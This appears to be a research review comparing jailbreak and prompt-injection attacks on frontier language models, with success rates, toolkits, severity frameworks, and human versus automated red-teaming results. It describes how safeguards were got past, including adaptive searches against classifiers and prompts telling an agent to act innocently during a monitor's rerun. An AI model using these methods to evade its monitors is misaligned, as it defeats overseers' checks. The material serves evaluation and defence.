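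A model without a universal jailbreak can still answer many individual requests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the RedDarwin tests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested TAP on 7,826 harmful requests, and Claude Fable 5 answered 393 of them (5.0%). Fixed encodings and role-plays succeeded in only 0.04% of attempts on the same model, which fits FAR.AI's result.

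The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices, because it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the size of the first screen and the threshold for a universal jailbreak. For a buyer or regulator, the important finding is that two widely available models failed against attacks that two others resisted.

### What benchmarks and toolkits standardise

Most researchers compare attacks with shared benchmarks and code instead of building their own tests. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) distinguish benchmarks that provide fixed requests and labels from software that runs the attacks.

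| Tool | What it standardises | Who controls the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, JailbreakBench | Requests and the labelling of replies | The researcher's own code |
| PyRIT, EasyJailbreak | Parts of attacks that users can recombine | A script |
| garak | Stored test prompts and detectors for the replies | A scanner that runs through them |
| HackAgent | The connection between attacker, target and scorer, and a log of every attempt | The chosen attack algorithm |
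| AJAR | The interface between an attack and the conversation | An agent that can undo turns, start new branches or add simulated tools |

*ClearHarm* points out that many benchmark questions are poor tests because they are only ambiguously harmful, so a model may answer them without breaking its developer's rules. Its own questions are unambiguously harmful, and attacks were less effective at getting harmful answers to them than to those in StrongREJECT and two other benchmarks.

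Results from HackAgent, the toolkit Franco used, show how much measured success rates can still depend on the judge. A scorer guided each attack and flagged successes, then a panel of five models from different companies reviewed them. At least four had to agree to confirm a success. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the flagged successes for TAP on Claude Fable 5.1 but only 15.5% for PAIR on Claude Opus 4.8. For PAIR, the scorer alone would have put the success rate at about 49% instead of 7.7%. The panel may be too strict, since one member judged only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judged between 58% and 67% harmful.

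Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because it was too expensive, so that model's results cover fewer attacks. The attacker model also changed before the Fable 5.1 tests, so TAP's higher success rate against Fable 5.1 (8.8%, compared with 5.0% against Fable 5) may partly reflect a stronger attacker.

### Whether published success rates reproduce

Success rates often change when someone else runs the attack, as they did for the Scots Gaelic translations and AutoDAN-Turbo. These changes are hard to interpret because the runs also differ in their requests, judges and budgets.

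Dou and Yang compared implementations of two attacks on 200 HarmBench requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with at most seven turns per conversation. X-Teaming succeeded on 65.0% of requests with its original code and 76.0% in AJAR. Crescendo succeeded on 87.5% in PyRIT and 91.0% in AJAR.

The gain for X-Teaming is probably real but less certain than the paper suggests. AJAR succeeded on 47 requests where the original code failed, and the original code succeeded on 25 where AJAR failed. A simple test on those 72 requests gives a p-value of about 0.01, while the paper reports one below 0.001. For Crescendo, the split was 22 to 15, which could easily be chance.

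AJAR also changed the attack by letting its agent remove a failed exchange from the conversation, which the agent did in 36 of the 47 cases that only AJAR solved. Two implementations of X-Teaming can therefore give the target different conversations. When Dou and Yang gave the target simulated tools, X-Teaming's rate fell to 55.5% and Crescendo's to 78.0%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. A rate measured in a plain chat may not apply to an agent.

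Publishing the code would help others find such differences. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, still lists fully reproducible attack code among its priorities. Its jailbreak benchmark measures how far a system's safety score falls under attack, and MLCommons reports that all 39 models scored lower under attack than in the ordinary safety test. Without the code, outsiders can't check how much of the drop depends on how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

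### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Success rates and prices don't show how much harm a jailbreak could do. FAR.AI, for example, checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. The question of harm became urgent in 2026, when Amazon got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards by rewording a security task. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the US government restricted exports of the model and that it was unavailable for three weeks, although weaker models could find the same security holes.

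In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of a framework for grading cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists its four factors:

- **Capability gain:** what new or restricted ability the jailbreak unlocks.
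- **Capability scope:** how broad or powerful that ability is.
- **Ease of deployment:** how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily others can find and reproduce it.

FAR.AI's prices are relevant mainly to the last factor, and the share of requests that a universal jailbreak unlocks is relevant to scope. Experts in the field need to test capability gain separately.

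In an earlier draft, Anthropic adds up scores for four similar factors to grade a jailbreak from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each grade is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Reviewers can raise the grade but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the grade is 0 however easy the jailbreak is to use.

In its draft, Anthropic measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the Fable 5 jailbreak should have received a low grade if other models could find the same flaws.

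Neither scheme lists the number of vulnerable models as a separate factor. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts it, on the grounds that a technique that works on ten models is more dangerous than one that works on a single model. The number matters if attackers can switch models, as FAR.AI's results suggest they can.

A common scale may also help researchers who report jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, complains that developers dispute the severity of reports and decide alone when to fix them. The Forum's framework could narrow disputes over severity, but many of the companies that would apply it would be grading their own models. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

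## Automated attacks and human red-teamers against defended systems

Anyone who tests a defence has to choose between attack programs and skilled people. Programs are cheaper and easier to rerun, but people might succeed where programs fail. How the two compare may also depend on the kind of defence. A developer can train a defence into the model or add classifiers that block harmful requests and replies. To beat the classifiers, an attacker needs a prompt that gets past them and that the model still answers usefully.

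### People against defences trained into the model

Human red-teamers did much better than automated attacks in one study of defended models. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced red-teamers to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, none with added classifiers, using 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people worked on each request separately, for at most 30 minutes each, and saw only the model's replies. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the models, using HarmBench's default settings.

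| Defence | People | PAIR | GCG | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| DERTA (refusal training that continues further into the reply) | 87.9% | 29.6% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

The fourth model, Cygnet, is a closed system from Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breakers. In its developers' own tests, the automated prompt attacks never succeeded, a better result than the open circuit-breaker model's, but people jailbroke Cygnet more often than the open model, on 70.4% of requests.

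Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison. The human red-teamers could hold a conversation with the model, and about 92% of their successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, while all six automated attacks used single-turn prompts. Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, would have been a closer match, but its developers had not released their code.

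The human red-teamers also cost far more. A successful attack on the circuit-breaker model took them 13.9 minutes on average, which costs about $14 at an assumed wage of $60 an hour. At the 1.5 cents per query in the earlier cost example, $14 would pay for roughly 930 PAIR queries, compared with the 90 that PAIR's original settings allow.

Nasr and colleagues later did much better against circuit breakers with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and reported a 100% success rate on HarmBench. They started from a model without safety training, gave it the description of the defence from its developers' paper, and let it work on each request in 32 sessions of five prompts. The attacker also had more access to the defended model than the human red-teamers did, because its score depended partly on the probability of a target string. The low automated success rates of 2024 therefore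 reflect the limits of standard programs at their default settings more than the limits of automation.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences in October 2025, including circuit breakers. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested their defences with fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose programs not adapted to the defence.

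Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Besides the trained attacker, they used an evolutionary search based on MAP-Elites, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. They ran GCG on only one defence, RPO, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than the trained attacker.

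Only RPO and circuit breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten defences protect against prompt injection. In the table, the search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
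| RPO | Adds optimised text to the prompt | Trained attacker | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Retrains the model | Trained attacker | 100% |
| StruQ | Retrains the model | Trained attacker | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Retrains the model | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Search | 90% |
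| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key | Trained attacker | Over 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a harmless task and compares its actions | Search | 89% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defence.

Knowing the defence raised the search's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%, with Llama-3.3-70B as the model. The attacker model generated prompts that told the agent to behave innocently during the rerun.

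The classifiers also disrupted ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its normal tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. A classifier tuned to interfere less might also stop fewer attacks.

But the defences' effect varied by model. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. The spotlighting result contradicts the researchers' claim that defences based on prompting add no robustness. They expect a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini too, but did not run one.

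Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence must survive automated attacks to be considered robust, but that surviving them does not prove that it is. This is consistent with *Claudini*'s proposal to make agent-written attacks a minimum test. Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers to attack their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to attack them too.

### A crowd against one search

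To compare automated attacks with human ones, Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants attacked AI agents with prompt injections, not jailbreaks. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but did not know whether it had a defence.

People and the search program both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69%, with up to 800 queries per combination. But this comparison gives the people as a group many chances to succeed and counts only a single run of the program. The program's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have raised its success rate.

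Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the program, and the program beat the other two participants. In this small sample, one run of the program did about as well as a committed person. The comparison is uneven, though, because people put more effort into some tasks than others.

The defences sometimes made people work harder. With MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With spotlighting, however, the share on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. These shares combine the work of experts, beginners and people who sent the same text repeatedly, so they are a poor measure of how well a skilled person would do.

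### Puzzles where automation did better

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security puzzles hosted by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. When users automated at least part of their work on a puzzle, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

In many of these puzzles, a model is instructed to protect a secret string, and the user has to extract it. The platform can confirm at once whether the string is correct, so the puzzles suit programs that make many small changes to a prompt and check each result. Success is harder to verify for a jailbreak, which usually has to draw out a detailed harmful answer that a fallible judge must recognise.

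In one puzzle, a script sent 614 queries before a misspelled table name got the model to reveal the secret. In another, a person found the secret in 12 attempts by asking for the answer to a riddle. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the difference in success rates is partly due to the number of attempts.

The comparison is also between people who used scripts and people who didn't, rather than between programs and people. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked by hand. Users chose their own method, and those who can write a script may be more skilled or more determined.

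How Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions may also have favoured automation. Their first rule classed any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a user who tried a puzzle twice and left would count as a manual failure. But users were more likely to automate hard puzzles, which should have lowered automation's average success rate.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones, partly because people had little reason to write a script for a puzzle they could solve by hand in two minutes.

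### What programs still find in recent Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* includes no comparison with human red-teamers, but it tests much newer models than the other studies. Franco ran four families of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later ran two of them on Fable 5.1. Besides TAP and PAIR, he used PAP, which rewrites each request once with a persuasion technique, and H4RM3L, which applies six fixed changes, such as encodings and role-plays. He ran TAP and PAP on all 7,826 requests and PAIR on roughly half.

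| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

TAP and PAIR produced 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 92% of those on Fable 5, although H4RM3L made about four times as many attempts. Feedback from the target may explain only part of this difference, since about half of TAP's successes on Fable 5 came in its first round, before the attacker model had received a reply. TAP also sends several prompts per request, while PAP uses a single rewrite.

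Fable 5.1 was almost as vulnerable to PAP as to TAP, so testing it only with adaptive attacks would miss how easily simple persuasion works on it. Success rates also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. On cybersecurity requests, PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.3% on Fable 5.

An earlier version of the study used three judges and a majority vote. One judge accepted 99–100% of the replies it evaluated, so one more vote was usually enough to confirm a jailbreak. The current version requires four votes out of five. Fable 5 was the most robust model at every threshold, but Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 only when a jailbreak needed at least three votes.

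Much of Fable 5's advantage came from how often it returned nothing. Across TAP and PAP, it replied to 56.1% of prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP is mostly a higher refusal rate. But a refusal still denies the attacker an answer, and the two models answered different prompts, so the adjusted rates don't show that they are equally easy to break. Fable 5 did clearly better against PAP even among answered prompts, where the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% on Opus 4.8.

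The study did not model the filters and monitoring that a deployed product may add. It also cannot show whether people would do better than these programs. The capability-gap relation predicts that people will find fewer jailbreaks as models improve, but it also came from experiments without human attackers.

### Classifiers around the model

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built input and output classifiers around an open model. The best existing attack they tested succeeded on none of the ClearHarm requests, while an attack designed to defeat the model and classifiers together succeeded on 71%. When they developed that attack on a different system, it succeeded on 33%.

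In more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, only one attack fully succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor exchanges with its models. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks for these classifiers and for GPT-5's input classifier, where the only feedback was whether each input was blocked.

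According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, these jailbreaks worked on a range of biological-misuse questions that the search had not used. AISI sets no minimum share of questions that a jailbreak must work on to count as universal, but Anthropic confirmed that this one would have met the standard in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report flaws. The scores in the table measure whether answers contain specific technical details, so they are not attack success rates.

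| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | About $330 | About $210 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Average score on new questions | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 tries | 39.9% | 94.3% |

With some further work on the prompts, the average score on Anthropic's system rose to 68%. The search attacked only the classifiers, so AISI used a basic jailbreak found by a person to overcome the models' own refusals. AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop.

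The $330 excludes most of the time and other resources an outsider would need for the attack. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans. If a provider closed each account after 1,000 queries, an outsider would need 660 accounts to make 660,000 queries.

UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring traffic in batches, since a search like this produces a suspicious pattern even if no single message looks suspicious. Better classifiers alone may not be enough, because attackers could run the same search against them. Anthropic and OpenAI have added countermeasures since AISI told them about the attack, so the scores describe the systems as AISI tested them. FAR.AI's leaderboard did not include searches of this kind.

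Attackers who get past the classifiers may also get answers nearly as good as the model's usual ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five benchmarks. On average, the jailbreaks reduced the performance of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 33.1%, but they reduced the performance of the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, by only 7.7%. AISI's attack caused almost no loss. The performance loss that Souly and colleagues found in older models is therefore a poor safeguard for newer ones.

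### Time, access and budget

None of these comparisons gives people and programs equal time, access and budget.

| Comparison | Time | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, people and six programs | 30 minutes per person; default settings for programs | People could hold conversations; two programs used gradients | People cost far more |
| Nasr and colleagues, people and search | People chose how long to spend | Both saw the agent's output; the program also saw classifiers' scores | Up to 800 queries for the program; no common limit |
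| Mulla and colleagues, manual and automated work | Users chose how long to spend | The same puzzles and replies | Users chose how many queries to send |
| UK AISI's search and earlier red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers | Months of development; over 3,700 hours of attacks by people | AISI was exempt from bans | No common limit |

Mulla and colleagues come closest to equal access, but their users chose which method to use and how much effort to make. For attacks on defended systems, the best comparison is between Nasr and colleagues' program and the three people who attempted every combination, but it is too small to settle the question.

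A fairer test would randomly assign skilled people to attempt the same jailbreak requests by hand, with a program, or using both methods. Each group would get the same feedback and the same budget, which would include the cost of developing any program it used. Researchers would also need to report individual as well as group results.
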